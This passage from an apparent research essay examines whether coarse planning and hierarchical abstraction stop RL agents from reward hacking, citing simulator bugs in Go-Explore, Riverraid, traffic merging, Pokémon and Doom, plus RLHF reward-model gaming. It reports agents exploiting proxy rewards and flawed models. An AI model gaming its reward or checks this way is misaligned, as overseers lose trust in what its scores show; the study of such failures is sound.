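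Steiner also concedes that optimization can be "hidden" from the starting context, either in the learned rule that decides which context comes next or in the more concrete contexts that fill in the details. If the robot chose route B, for example, it would open a context for driving and plan again there. If its goal in that context were to reach the end of the route, it would normally have no reason to trigger the bug. But if its goal were to raise the trip's score, and the context represented wheel movements, it could find the bug. The robot would then learn to value route B at 100 in the starting context and choose it, even though that context still wouldn't represent the bug.

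One objection to Steiner's proposal is that it amounts to telling agents not to think creatively. He answers that a context agent can deliberately take an action such as "design a new solution", and that a search within a complicated context can produce surprises. This answer defends the agent's abilities well but weakens the case for its safety, because the same search could find an exploit.

### Would a sensible agent look for plans it overrates?

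Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument against designs in which one part of an agent proposes plans, another part grades them, and the agent's only aim is to get the highest grade. Any grader makes mistakes, so picking the highest-graded of many plans favours those whose grades are too high. This effect is called the *optimizer's curse*.

The curse grows with the number of plans. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and the grader's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-graded of eight plans will be overrated by about 1.4 points on average, and the best-graded of eight million by about 5.3. If the grader occasionally makes enormous errors, as a buggy simulator does, a large search can pick a plan that is overrated by much more.

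Turner illustrates his argument with two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard, and the other wants to work hard. As the first child becomes more intelligent, he studies how his mother judges plans and looks for ways to exploit her judgment. He might discover that his model of her predicts a rating of ten million if he writes strange symbols on a blackboard while tilting his head. The second child has no reason to look for such a trick, because the trick would not involve any work.

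Turner thinks a well-formed agent would be like the second child. It would consider a few plans, as people do, and avoid searching through every possible plan because it would know that such a search tends to find plans it has misjudged.

Critics reply that a capable planning module will find the overrated plans anyway. They describe an agent with one neural network that suggests actions, another that predicts their results and a third that estimates how good those results are. The agent searches through predicted futures and acts on the one with the highest estimate. If the third network overrates some unusual future, the search will favour it, whether or not the agent wants to fool itself.

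Turner's defenders respond that training strengthens the habits of thought that led to success, which are unlikely to include looking for flaws in one's own judgment. The critics answer that a new environment can expose flaws that never mattered in training, and the agent may mistake a plan it overrates for an unusually clever idea.

Both sides are partly right about coarse planners. The planning module will exploit errors in the scores of the plans it compares, so it may well choose something like the boat's lagoon if the proxy reward overvalues it. But becoming more capable doesn't give it new plans to compare. As long as the robot's planner ranks only routes, better predictions or more time won't let it choose wheel movements.

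However, Turner's argument does little to help the robot's designer if the robot simply wants a high score. The bug does give 100 points, so an agent that pursues it has not misjudged anything by its own standards. The argument applies only if the agent already wants the parcel delivered and treats the score as evidence of delivery. A coarse abstraction doesn't solve the separate problem of training such an agent.

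Another criticism of Turner applies more directly to coarse planning. Considering only two or three plans does not in itself protect against exploits. The protection depends on how the agent came up with the plans, and an extensive search that favours high scores could already have produced them.

### Where the other 20 bits could come from

The optimistic argument establishes a limit on the planner's own search. With eight routes and a controller that drives at random, no planner can trigger the bug on more than one trip in a million. The argument applies to the whole agent only if nothing else supplies the remaining 20 bits. Premises 3, 4 and 5 each rule out a possible source of those bits.

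Premise 3 rules out the controller as a source of the exploit. If training adjusted the controller to raise the trip's score, it could make the bug more frequent. It would need to supply only about 14.4 of the 20 bits to increase the frequency from one trip in a million to one in 46. Beyond that point, the planner would start choosing route B, so both parts of the agent would favour the exploit.

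Premise 4 rules out the process that produced the abstraction as a source of the exploit. Suppose that process split route B into two macro-actions, one that drove it normally and one that made the movements that trigger the bug. The planner would have nine options instead of eight, and choosing among them would take 3.2 bits instead of 3. It would score 100 the first time it tried the new option. The planner would need hardly any more search than before, because the process that defined its options had already found the bug.

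Premise 5 rules out the planner itself investigating surprising scores. Suppose the robot triggers the bug by chance, and the planner notices that a route that usually scores 8 has just scored 100. If the planner can retrieve a record of the wheel movements, it can add them to its list of options. In a simulator that starts every trip from the same state and has no randomness of its own, repeating the movements would score 100 again, so the planner would have obtained all 20 bits from one lucky trip.

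## Experiments that vary how finely an agent acts and observes

The delivery robot example illustrates how coarse planning could keep an agent away from a bug, but it can't show whether real agents behave this way. To find out, researchers need to vary how finely an agent acts or observes and measure how gaming changes.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt made the earliest systematic attempt at such experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated COVID-19 epidemic, a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true objectives. In five of the nine cases, agents with larger neural networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, true reward fell suddenly because agents above a certain size switched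 to a different kind of behaviour.

One of the sudden falls happened where cars join a highway from a ramp. The true objective was to keep commutes short and acceleration low, but the proxy replaced commute time with average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their car on the ramp. The far more numerous cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. But the average commute got longer, because the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

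A coarse planner could represent this exploit as "wait on the ramp". The experiment therefore shows that more capable agents can do more gaming, but not that they need fine detail to do it.

### Rounding a driver's actions

Network size was the main thing that Pan and colleagues varied. They also ran three smaller checks, two of which bear on coarseness.

| What they increased | Environment | Effect on proxy reward | Effect on true reward |
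|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | All four | Usually rose | Fell in five of nine cases |
| Training time | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | Roughly constant | Fell |
| Amount of random testing | COVID-19 | No clear change | Fell slightly |

To vary the precision of actions, they rounded each acceleration the traffic agent chose to the nearest multiple of a step size. With a step size of 0.5, for example, 0.73 becomes 0.5 and −0.1 becomes 0. They kept the network size fixed. As the step size shrank, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell.

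The agents with coarser actions did less harm, but this does not clearly support the optimistic argument. An exploit has to earn extra proxy reward, and finer control earned these agents none. Perhaps several ways of driving scored equally well on the proxy, and training with finer actions settled on a worse one. Rounding may also have helped simply because it turns small accelerations into zero, and the true objective penalizes acceleration.

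Rounding is also very different from planning over an abstraction. The agent still chose an acceleration at every time step, and training still reinforced whatever earned reward. If accelerations range from −1 to 1, a step size of 0.1 leaves 21 possible actions and a step size of 1 leaves three. Pan and colleagues' test runs for the merging task lasted 270 steps, so even an agent with three actions could choose among 3<sup>270</sup> sequences, or about 428 bits of selection. With 21 actions, it would have about 1,186 bits. Both are far more than the 20 bits needed to single out one way of driving in a million.

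Pan and colleagues motivate the experiment with a car that corrects its course every millisecond instead of every second. But the experiment varies rounding, which changes only the size of each correction. Varying the time between decisions would have been a closer test of macro-actions.

### Better information about an epidemic

In the COVID-19 environment, the agent decides each day whether to tighten, relax or keep the social distancing rules, which have five levels of severity. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. Pan and colleagues increased the rate of random testing, which gave the agent more accurate information about the epidemic. The proxy reward combined infections with the severity of the rules, and the true reward also included political cost. With more testing, the agent earned about the same proxy reward and slightly less true reward.

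Their comparison of network sizes suggests a possible reason. The larger network tightened the rules earlier, before hospitals showed signs of strain. This kept intensive care use and the average severity of the rules low, but people might resent restrictions when they see no danger. More testing could make acting early easier. A coarse planner could also choose this policy, since "tighten the rules early" requires no fine detail.

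More observation can also partly make up for noise, but it can't help an agent distinguish two states that an abstraction has merged. When too little testing makes the infection count unreliable, for example, the agent can still recover much of the missing information by combining several days of results.

### The plane that stopped moving

The only simulator bug the study reported was in Riverraid, a game in which the player flies a plane over a river and scores points by destroying enemies. Pan and colleagues treated the game's score as the true reward, but rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The two rewards mostly increased together, because agents with larger networks flew better and earned points by passing checkpoints. But some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the beginning of the level while the simulator kept running,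 so the plane could survive for a long time without shooting.

These agents had no coarse planner and chose among 18 basic actions using the raw pixels of the screen. Pan and colleagues varied the precision of actions only in their traffic experiments, so we can't tell from this bug whether coarser control would have prevented the exploit. A coarse planner could still exploit the bug by choosing "stay at the start" if ordinary flying is enough to stop the plane, but not if the bug requires a particular sequence of button presses.

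### How a coarser novelty reward stopped one exploit

The Pokémon agent that collected rewards from flickering flowers offers a more direct comparison, because the exploit stopped when its designer changed one setting. In an account that Dharna and colleagues collected, Peter Whidden describes training the agent to play Pokémon Red. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a significant reward, such as a badge for defeating a gym leader, so Whidden encouraged exploration by adding a reward for seeing something new. His program compared each new screen with stored, shrunken copies of earlier ones. If none was similar enough, the agent got a reward and the program stored the new screen.

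At first this worked well, and the agent soon left the starting room. Once outside, it stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and other characters walked around. These movements kept combining to produce new screens, so the agent could collect novelty rewards without going anywhere. Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new. The animations then stopped earning repeated rewards, and the agent explored the rest of the map.

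The threshold acts like a state abstraction because it determines which screens count as the same, but it belongs to the reward function rather than the agent. Raising it removed the reward for watching flowers, whereas the optimistic argument concerns agents that overlook an exploit that would still be rewarded. The program had already made the screens coarser by shrinking them, but the moving flowers still changed the shrunken copies enough to count as new. A much higher threshold would presumably have made new places count as familiar.

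Dharna and colleagues point out that this exploit would not have worked if the agent had observed only that flowers were present, not their exact shape or colour. But they caution that this change may just move the problem to a higher level, where the agent could find other ways to trigger novelty. For example, an agent that received a list of nearby characters might stand in a busy street and collect a reward for each new combination, which a coarse planner could also represent.

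### Go-Explore's coarse memory

The Go-Explore algorithm uses coarseness to organize its search. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) designed it for games in which rewards are rare, such as the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may have to make hundreds of precise moves between rewards.

Go-Explore records the screens it has reached but merges similar ones. It converts each screen to greyscale, shrinks it from 160 by 210 pixels to 11 by 8, and reduces the brightness of each pixel to 8 levels. Screens that become identical belong to the same *cell*. Each pixel of the small image averages roughly 380 of the original ones.

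The search repeatedly picks a cell from memory, returns the game to the exact state saved there, and takes up to 100 random actions. When it reaches a new cell, it stores the sequence of actions that led there, the score and the complete state of the game. When it reaches a known cell with a higher score than before, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the stored sequence and state with the new ones.

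This replacement rule selects for details that the cells leave out. Two sequences that end in the same cell look equally good on the coarse map, but Go-Explore keeps the one with the higher score. It also keeps the exact game state that sequence produced, including any timers and enemy positions that the small image doesn't show. Later searches start from that state and can make use of those details.

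*Leakage*, which is not an established term, here means selection for proxy reward that affects details the planner does not represent. Go-Explore is not a full planner, because it has no model of the game and explores at random. But it organizes its search around coarse states, and selection for reward still affects the details those states leave out.

It also found a bug in the treasure room, the last room of each level in Montezuma's Revenge. Gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing there until the game moves the player to the next level. A specific sequence of actions triggers the bug, which players call the "treasure room curse" and which lets the player stay and collect gems indefinitely. Of 100 runs with the small greyscale images, 57 completed the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring sequence exploited the bug.

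The cells probably did not guide the search towards the curse, because the room presumably looks much the same in an 11-by-8 image whether or not the curse is active. The difference was in the score. A sequence that stayed in the room longer collected more gems, so it could replace a sequence that ended in the same cell without using the curse.

Go-Explore's actions were fairly coarse too. It could choose an action only on every fourth frame, and at each choice it had a 95 percent chance of repeating the previous action. Actions therefore lasted about 80 frames on average, or more than a second. This did not prevent the exploit, but each run had plenty of chances to find it, since its 1.2 billion frames would take about 230 days to play at normal speed.

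### What a finer description changed

Ecoffet and colleagues also tried cells that recorded the player's position, the room, the level, and the rooms where the player had found any keys it still held. None of the highest-scoring sequences in these runs exploited the bug. The researchers attribute the difference to a rule that divided a cell's weight in the search by ten for each level it lay behind the furthest level reached so far. The search therefore tended to move on instead of returning to earlier treasure rooms, and completing many levels eventually scored more than exploiting the bug. The average best score rose from about 57,000 to about 148,000.

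In this comparison, the version with less gaming had the more informative description. Information about the level let the search favour progress, which the small images could not reliably show. The two versions also used different rules for choosing cells, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of the description alone. Still, it suggests that what an abstraction distinguishes can matter more than how much detail it removes.

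Coarse cells failed to block a bug in the first game, and a second game, Pitfall, shows that they can also hide rewards that the designer wants the agent to find. With small greyscale images as cells, Go-Explore found about 22 rooms and no rewards. Ecoffet and colleagues think this is because many importantly different situations in Pitfall look almost identical. In preliminary tests with 16 brightness levels instead of 8, the search found up to 30 rooms before it ran out of memory. With cells based on position and room number, it found all 255 rooms and averaged about 70,000 points.

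In an earlier post, *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) argue that the more states a cell merges, the more intelligently the agent must explore from it to reach cells that are really different. Designers could therefore make up for coarse cells by training a better low-level explorer. But this would move optimization into the details that the coarse description was supposed to leave alone, which complicates the argument that coarse planning prevents exploits.

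### Why the winning sequences were brittle

Go-Explore's stored sequences worked only in a game that behaved identically every time. Researchers often make Atari games less predictable by forcing the player to do nothing for up to 30 frames at the start. This delay changes the timing of hazards and enemies, so the stored sequences fail. The sequences must have depended on timing as well as on the rooms and positions that a coarse description might include.

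Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that can cross a busy highway on foot or take a longer route over a bridge. No policy could cross on foot reliably, but if the cars move in exactly the same way on every attempt, the search will eventually find a sequence of steps that avoids them all. The search will then choose the highway over the bridge, because it ranks each route by the best single attempt it has found, and the highway route is shorter. A planner that compared the average results of "cross on foot" and "take the bridge" would choose the bridge.

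Ecoffet and colleagues trained neural networks on the stored sequences to get reliable players, using a version of the game with random delays and repeated actions. Such noise might prevent exploits that need exact timing. But the team filtered out the sequences that used the treasure room curse before this training, so their results don't show whether that exploit would still have worked with the noise.

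The follow-up paper *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that Go-Explore's exploration phase found sequences with superhuman scores in all 55 Atari games tested. These scores show how much a search can achieve when it combines a coarse memory with selection for score, but they don't show how many of the sequences used bugs.

### Macro-actions in language models and robots

A more direct test would train agents in a simulator with a known bug, vary only how coarse their choices are, and count how often they exploit the bug. Searches of the research literature from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment. Several studies compare coarse and fine actions in language models and robots, but they measure performance or learning speed rather than gaming.

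Language models write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a separate reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and training adjusts the language model to score higher on that prediction. The predicted preference is a proxy reward, because a response can score higher without being better.

Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MA-RLHF*, grouped tokens into macro-actions during this training. One experiment compared single tokens with groups of 3, 5 and 10, and with treating the whole response as one action. Every grouping earned a higher score from the reward model than single tokens did. In summarizing posts, whole responses earned the highest reward-model score, but groups of five did best when GPT-4, another language model, judged the summaries for qualities such as relevance and coherence.

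The coarsest actions did not earn a lower proxy score or a better independent judgement, though one might expect either result if coarse actions made the reward model harder to game. The gap between the two measures could even be a sign of gaming, although Chai and colleagues' explanation is that treating a whole response as one action sacrifices fine control. GPT-4 is also an imperfect judge. In comparisons of summaries, it agreed with human judges only 58 percent of the time for the smaller model and 64 percent for the larger one.

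With these macro-actions, the language model still chooses each token separately. Grouping the tokens changes only how training distributes credit for the reward, so if an odd phrase raises the score, training can still make each of its tokens more likely.

The same is true of the method in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The method starts a new segment of text wherever the next token is hard to predict, and a reward model scores each segment. Training then divides that score equally among the segment's tokens. The paper reports competitive results on three standard benchmarks, which measure response quality but not whether coarser segments reduce gaming.

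*S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that a mismatch between coarse rewards and fine updates could make gaming worse. When a response gets a single score at the end, training tends to push most of its tokens in the same direction, whether or not they contributed to the score. A few tokens or patterns with a large influence on the reward model can then dominate what the language model learns. The argument is theoretical and doesn't rest on a measured comparison, but it is a reason to doubt that coarse feedback alone would prevent gaming.

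In robotics, *action chunking* means predicting several future actions at once and carrying them out without reconsidering each one. As with a macro-action, the robot makes fewer decisions, but each decision specifies a full list of detailed movements. A robot that chooses among chunks can therefore select exact movements, unlike a planner that chooses "go to the storage room" and leaves the movements to a controller. *SEAR* (2026), which uses chunking in reinforcement learning, notes that chunking greatly enlarges the set of possible actions. Its comparisons measure how often robots succeed at their tasks.

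*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares choosing actions in chunks with choosing them one at a time, in robots that learn by copying demonstrations. Much of the benefit of chunking comes from basing actions on slightly older observations, and robots trained to choose single actions from delayed observations often do just as well. The robots were not trained to maximize a reward, so these experiments could not have revealed reward hacking at either level of detail.

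## How hierarchical agents can still exploit details the plan leaves out

Go-Explore kept whichever action sequence scored higher, so selection for score also acted on details that its coarse map left out. The same can happen in *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, where a high-level policy directs one or more low-level policies, because the low-level policies usually learn too. Premise 3 of the optimistic argument rules this out, and the delivery robot satisfied that premise only because its controller drove at random.

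Missing details can also mislead the planner. A coarse planner needs a model of what its macro-actions achieve, and if the model is wrong, the planner may pursue a reward it will never receive.

### What low-level controllers learn from

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang et al., 2019) compares two common hierarchical designs on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk through a maze or push blocks. In both, the high-level policy makes a new choice every few time steps (ten by default) and learns from the total proxy reward over those steps. The designs differ in how they train the low-level policy.

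In the *options* design, the high-level policy picks one of several low-level policies, and training adjusts each of them to earn as much proxy reward as possible. In the *goal-conditioned* design, the high-level policy sets a target, such as a position two metres ahead, and a single low-level policy learns to reach it. If $x_t$ is the robot's position and $g_t$ is the target, the low-level reward at each step is

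$$r_t = -\lVert x_t - g_t \rVert,$$

so the robot loses less when it is closer. The proxy reward does not appear in this formula. If two ways of walking bring the robot equally close to the target, they earn the low-level policy the same amount, even if one of them also raises the proxy reward.

The options design violates premise 3 because each low-level policy learns from the same reward as a *flat* agent (one without a hierarchy) and chooses detailed actions in the same way. The goal-conditioned design comes closer to satisfying the premise. Klissarov and colleagues describe many methods that give each option its own objective, separate from the environment's reward.

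The treasure room curse in Montezuma's Revenge, for example, raises the score without taking the player anywhere. A controller trained on the score could learn to exploit it, but one trained to reach the exit would not be rewarded for doing so.

But some exploits make a subgoal easier to reach. The simulated robot that hooked its legs together moved along the ground, so a controller trained to cross a room could learn to slide across it. In Minecraft, the phantom crafting table appears in the inventory, so it would satisfy a controller's subgoal of having a crafting table if the program checked only the inventory. In either case, the planner could choose an ordinary macro-action and the controller could carry it out with an exploit.

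### A robot that rehearses

Suppose the delivery robot's controller now learns from the trip's score. Before each trip along route B, this invented controller tries $n$ random ways of driving in the simulator, and then it repeats the best one on the trip itself. The simulator has no randomness, so a repeated drive earns the same score. The chance that the controller finds the one-in-a-million bug is

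$$P(n) = 1 - (1 - 0.000001)^n.$$

A trip along route B scores 100 if the controller finds the bug and 8 if it doesn't, for an average of $8 + 92\,P(n)$. The honest route still scores 10.

| Drives tried before each trip | Chance of finding the bug | Average score of route B | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 8.09 | Honest route |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 8.92 | Honest route |
| 22,000 | 2.2% | 10.002 | Route B |
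| 100,000 | 9.5% | 16.8 | Route B |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 66.2 | Route B |

The planner switches when $P(n)$ exceeds 2/92, at about 22,000 tries. Picking the best of 22,000 drives is about 14.4 bits of selection, the amount the controller needed to supply in the earlier calculation. The planner still makes only a 3-bit choice. With 100,000 tries, it sends the robot along route B every time, and the robot triggers the bug about 95,000 times as often as it would if the controller drove route B at random.

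The planner doesn't need to know why route B has improved. As Klissarov and colleagues explain, an agent that plans with options can use an *option model*, which predicts where each option will end and how much reward the agent will collect on the way. If an option lasts $\tau$ steps and earns rewards $R_1, R_2, \dots, R_\tau$, the model stores only the average of

$$R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{\tau-1} R_\tau,$$

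where $\gamma$ is the discount for delay. For the robot, this comes down to one number per route. Rehearsal raises the number for route B from 8 to 16.8, and the option model contains nothing about wheel movements or bugs. This is the "hidden" optimization that Steiner acknowledged in his context agents.

The calculation assumes that the controller rehearses afresh before every trip. If it rehearsed only once and then always repeated its best drive, 16.8 would be an average across many robots. After 100,000 tries, 9.5 percent of the robots would score 100 on every trip along route B, and the rest would always score 8. The threshold of 22,000 would no longer matter, because any robot that had found the bug would prefer route B as soon as its planner tried it.

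An engineer could then complete the search without meaning to. Suppose the engineer trains 1,000 robots, each of which rehearses only 1,000 drives, and keeps the one with the highest score. Together the robots rehearse a million drives, so there is a 63 percent chance that at least one finds the bug. If one does, and every planner tries route B at least once, the engineer will keep a robot that exploits the bug.

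Training the controller only to reach the end of the route could prevent all this. If every drive along route B arrives at the same time, rehearsal won't make the controller more likely to trigger the bug, which would still occur on one trip in a million even after a million tries. But if the bug also throws the robot forward to its destination, a controller that prefers early arrival would learn to trigger it without ever seeing the trip's score, and the planner would see route B's average rise as before.

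The planner also has to keep trying route B to discover that it has improved. Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024), in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a moving target problem, because the same high-level action can earn much more later in training, once the low-level agent has learned to carry it out. If the planner settled on the honest route early and never tried route B again, it would miss the exploit, but also any legitimate improvement in the controller's driving, so designers have good reason to keep planners exploring.

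### Subgoal rewards are proxies too

A reward for reaching a subgoal is a proxy for what the designer wants from the controller, and the controller can exploit it. Schiewer and colleagues trained goal-seeking agents whose reward depended on their distance from a goal. When distance was penalized, the agents sometimes ignored the goal and went to a state that ended the episode, because this stopped the penalties.

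Suppose an agent starts six metres from its goal, moves one metre per step, and after each step receives a penalty equal to its remaining distance in metres. Walking to the goal gives a total penalty of 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15. If the episode also ends when the agent reaches a place one metre in the opposite direction, going there gives a total penalty of only 7.

When the penalty was turned into a positive reward for being close, the agents did the opposite and avoided states that ended the episode, often even when one of those states was the goal. In navigation tasks, agents also jittered around goals they had already reached, because staying nearby kept the reward high or the penalty low. Schiewer and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the environment's own ending from the goal-seeking agent and ending its training run when it reaches the goal.

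In these failures, the controller earns its own reward in ways that reduce the planner's. The jittering, for instance, made trips longer and earned less of the environment's reward. A subgoal reward can therefore stop a controller from pursuing the proxy score, but the controller can exploit the subgoal reward instead.

Distance is an especially risky subgoal reward when the most direct path is blocked. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, tested planners in a simulation of two rooms joined by a doorway, where an agent on the wrong side of the wall can be close to its goal but still have a long way to walk. On the 100-step version of the task, one standard planner succeeded in 13.3 percent of attempts when it tried to minimize the distance to the goal in a learned model's internal representation, and in 73.0 percent when it used a learned estimate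 of the remaining travel time instead.

Better predictions would not necessarily solve this problem. Sommer and Schilling prove that two models that predict the world equally well can still differ on which of two goals is closer, because they represent distance differently.

### Hierarchy also helps agents explore

In experiments by Nachum and colleagues, hierarchical agents learned tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress. The researchers traced most of this advantage to better exploration. When they trained a flat agent on experience that a hierarchical agent had collected, the flat agent did about as well as the hierarchical one on three of the four tasks, with suitable settings.

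They did not look for exploits, but better exploration should help an agent come across bugs as well as solutions. The test with the flat agent also suggests that if a hierarchical robot triggered a bug by accident, a flat agent that learned from its records might learn to repeat it.

The high-level policy in these experiments was also much less coarse than the delivery robot's planner. A policy that sets a new target every ten steps makes 50 choices in a 500-step episode. Even if it could distinguish only 16 targets each time, its choices would total 200 bits, ten times the number needed to single out one way of driving out of a million. So even if the controller learns only to reach its targets, the high-level policy could select for proxy reward in considerable detail by setting many targets close together.

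### Fireballs that vanished only in the model

*Model exploitation* means choosing plans that score well only because the agent's model of the world is wrong. *RENEW* (2026), which proposes using preferences to repair such models, explains that a learned model is never perfect, so a policy optimized inside it can find events that the model predicts wrongly. The policy then gets high rewards that disappear in the true environment.

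In a well-known case, an agent kept fireballs from forming in a learned model of Doom. For *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) collected 10,000 runs of the game in which the player acted at random, and used them to train two neural networks. One compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and the other predicted the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted a controller with only 1,088 parameters to survive as long as possible in the predicted game. A run could last up to 2,100 time steps, or about a minute.

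In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from shooting at all in some runs. When a fireball did start to form, the controller's movements made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that policies like this usually work by reaching situations unlike those in the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. The controller also had access to the prediction network's internal memory, which they compare to letting a player see inside the game engine.

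The learned model described Doom coarsely and did not track the exact number of monsters. This coarseness gave the controller an exploit that the real game lacked, rather than protecting against exploits.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the model harder to exploit by adding randomness to its predictions. They adjusted the amount with a setting called *temperature*, trained a controller at each temperature, and then tested each controller in the real game.

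| Temperature | Average survival in the model (steps) | Average survival in the real game (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy survived for 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the controller did, so the model was wrong for every policy and the controller did not need to find a special trick to score well.

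At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and training in it produced the best controller. Individual runs varied widely, but overall, a high score in the model was not evidence of skill, and some noise made the score more reliable.

### Exploitation at the coarse level

The Doom controller had a coarse description of the state but still chose an action at every time step. Schiewer and colleagues studied model exploitation in an agent that also planned over longer actions. The agent had two learned models, a lower one that predicted the environment one step at a time and an upper one that usually predicted eight.

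Each of the upper level's actions was a short code that a neural network created by compressing a sequence of lower-level actions. In the simplest environment, a sequence of eight actions consisted of 16 numbers, and the codes that worked best had four or eight numbers. The reward for each sequence was the average of the rewards within it.

The upper-level agent chose a code with high expected reward. The upper model predicted the resulting state, which became the goal for a lower-level agent. The lower-level agent had eight steps to reach that state, and the upper level did not specify how.

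Schiewer and colleagues tested this design in four environments: an open area to navigate, a maze with a rolling ball, a robot arm with two joints, and a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah. At best, it matched a flat agent that learned from a single model, and it did clearly worse on HalfCheetah, which requires precise timing.

To test whether model exploitation was the cause, they changed the navigation task so that entering a target circle earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. An agent could then earn the reward only once in the real environment. In an imagined trip, the agent could earn it repeatedly if the upper model predicted the reward somewhere without also predicting that the episode would end there.

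The upper-level agent found places like this along the edge of the circle. In its imagined trips, it stayed there and collected reward on several steps. In the real environment, it headed efficiently for the circle and then jittered close to it or moved away.

Schiewer and colleagues measured the share of imagined trips in which an agent earned positive reward more than once. This share fell to a low, stable level for the flat agent after about 15,000 to 20,000 steps of real experience, but it was substantially higher for the upper level of the hierarchical agent.

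A further experiment pointed to the cause. The researchers started imagined trips from positions in a ring around the circle and gave the upper model two sets of codes. When the codes were made from real action sequences, the area where the model predicted reward overlapped the area where it predicted the end of the episode, as it should, but the two areas diverged when the upper-level agent chose the codes.

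The model was fairly accurate about behaviour in its training data, but the upper-level agent was choosing codes unlike any in that data. Compressing real action sequences produces only some of the possible codes, and the agent could choose any possible code.

Ordinary experience may not correct this error. If a flat agent tries an unusual action, it observes the result, and training can correct the model. But if the upper-level agent chooses a strange code, the agent below carries out real movements towards the predicted goal, and compressing those movements may give a familiar code. The model would then get no new information about the strange one. Schiewer and colleagues say they could not easily fix this without direct control over how the codes were made, although restricting the agent to a fixed list of codes would ensure that each one had a real counterpart.

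The evidence is weaker for the other environments. In all four, the upper-level agent's choices led to unfamiliar model states, which Schiewer and colleagues regard as a precondition for exploitation but not proof of it. They suspect exploitation in the arm and HalfCheetah tasks but could not show it directly. In the maze, an agent could collect the reward repeatedly by staying near the target, so imagining repeated rewards was not an error. The original navigation task gave only small penalties, so there was no reward to collect at the edge of the circle.

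These findings complicate a common argument for long actions. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a model of long actions needs fewer predictions to cover the same stretch of time, so its errors have fewer chances to accumulate. This is true, but the upper model failed because the agent queried it about actions it had never learned. A planner that chooses from eight named routes would avoid this problem because it cannot invent a ninth, though its estimate of one of the eight could still be wrong.

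### Imagined rewards and real ones

Suppose the delivery robot's planner starts with a learned model that predicts a score of 12 for route D, which really scores 6. The planner will choose route D at first. If it gives the model's prediction as much weight as four real trips, its estimate for route D will fall below 10 after three trips, and it will return to the honest route.

Once the controller has learned to trigger the simulator bug, the robot actually receives 100 points for taking route B. Further trips therefore reinforce the planner's estimate that the route is worth taking.

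Schiewer and colleagues describe how a model's errors are usually corrected. The agent applies what it learned in the model to the real environment, and the resulting data contradict the model exactly where the agent was exploiting it. For more difficult tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber recommend a similar cycle of collecting real experience and improving the model and controller. The model can still be wrong about parts of the world that the agent rarely visits, and in its predictions for the strange codes at the upper level.

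Model exploitation therefore usually makes an agent worse at earning proxy reward, while exploiting a simulator makes it better. The optimistic argument is about exploits that actually earn reward, so cases like the vanishing fireballs do not refute it. They show that an abstraction can introduce errors that attract a planner, and that a coarse planner may fail by pursuing rewards that don't exist, even if it never finds a real exploit.

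But the difference depends on what counts as the real environment, because a simulator is also a model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) classifies behaviour that works in simulation but fails in reality as model exploitation. By that standard, box surfing exploited a wrong model of how bodies move, and it would fail in a real arena. Nothing corrected the seekers because they trained and received reward only in the simulator.

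The same paper gives a formal definition. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ when the world works according to $T$, and let $T'$ be an imperfect model of that world. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{but} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

In other words, the policy that is better in the real world looks worse in the model. This is Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability, with two models of the world in place of two reward functions. The paper proves that when the set of possible policies is large enough, exploitation is essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks all policies correctly, or all policies score the same in either the real world or the model.

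A coarse planner with a short list of plans does not necessarily escape this result. A short list does help with reward hacking, since under mild conditions some simplified reward never reverses the order of two policies on the list. But the paper shows that those conditions do not guarantee an equally harmless simplified model of the world.

Like Skalse and colleagues' theorem, these results concern whether a bad pair of policies exists, not whether an agent will find it. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a weaker form of exploitation cannot occur. This guarantee may not help coarse planners much, because the main reason to plan coarsely is to look far ahead.

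### When a learned model replaces the simulator

Dharna and colleagues observe that learned models are increasingly replacing hand-written simulators. If a policy trains entirely inside a fixed learned model, the model's errors act like simulator bugs. The policy earns reward for exploiting them during training, and no new data expose the errors. The exploit fails only when the policy is deployed.

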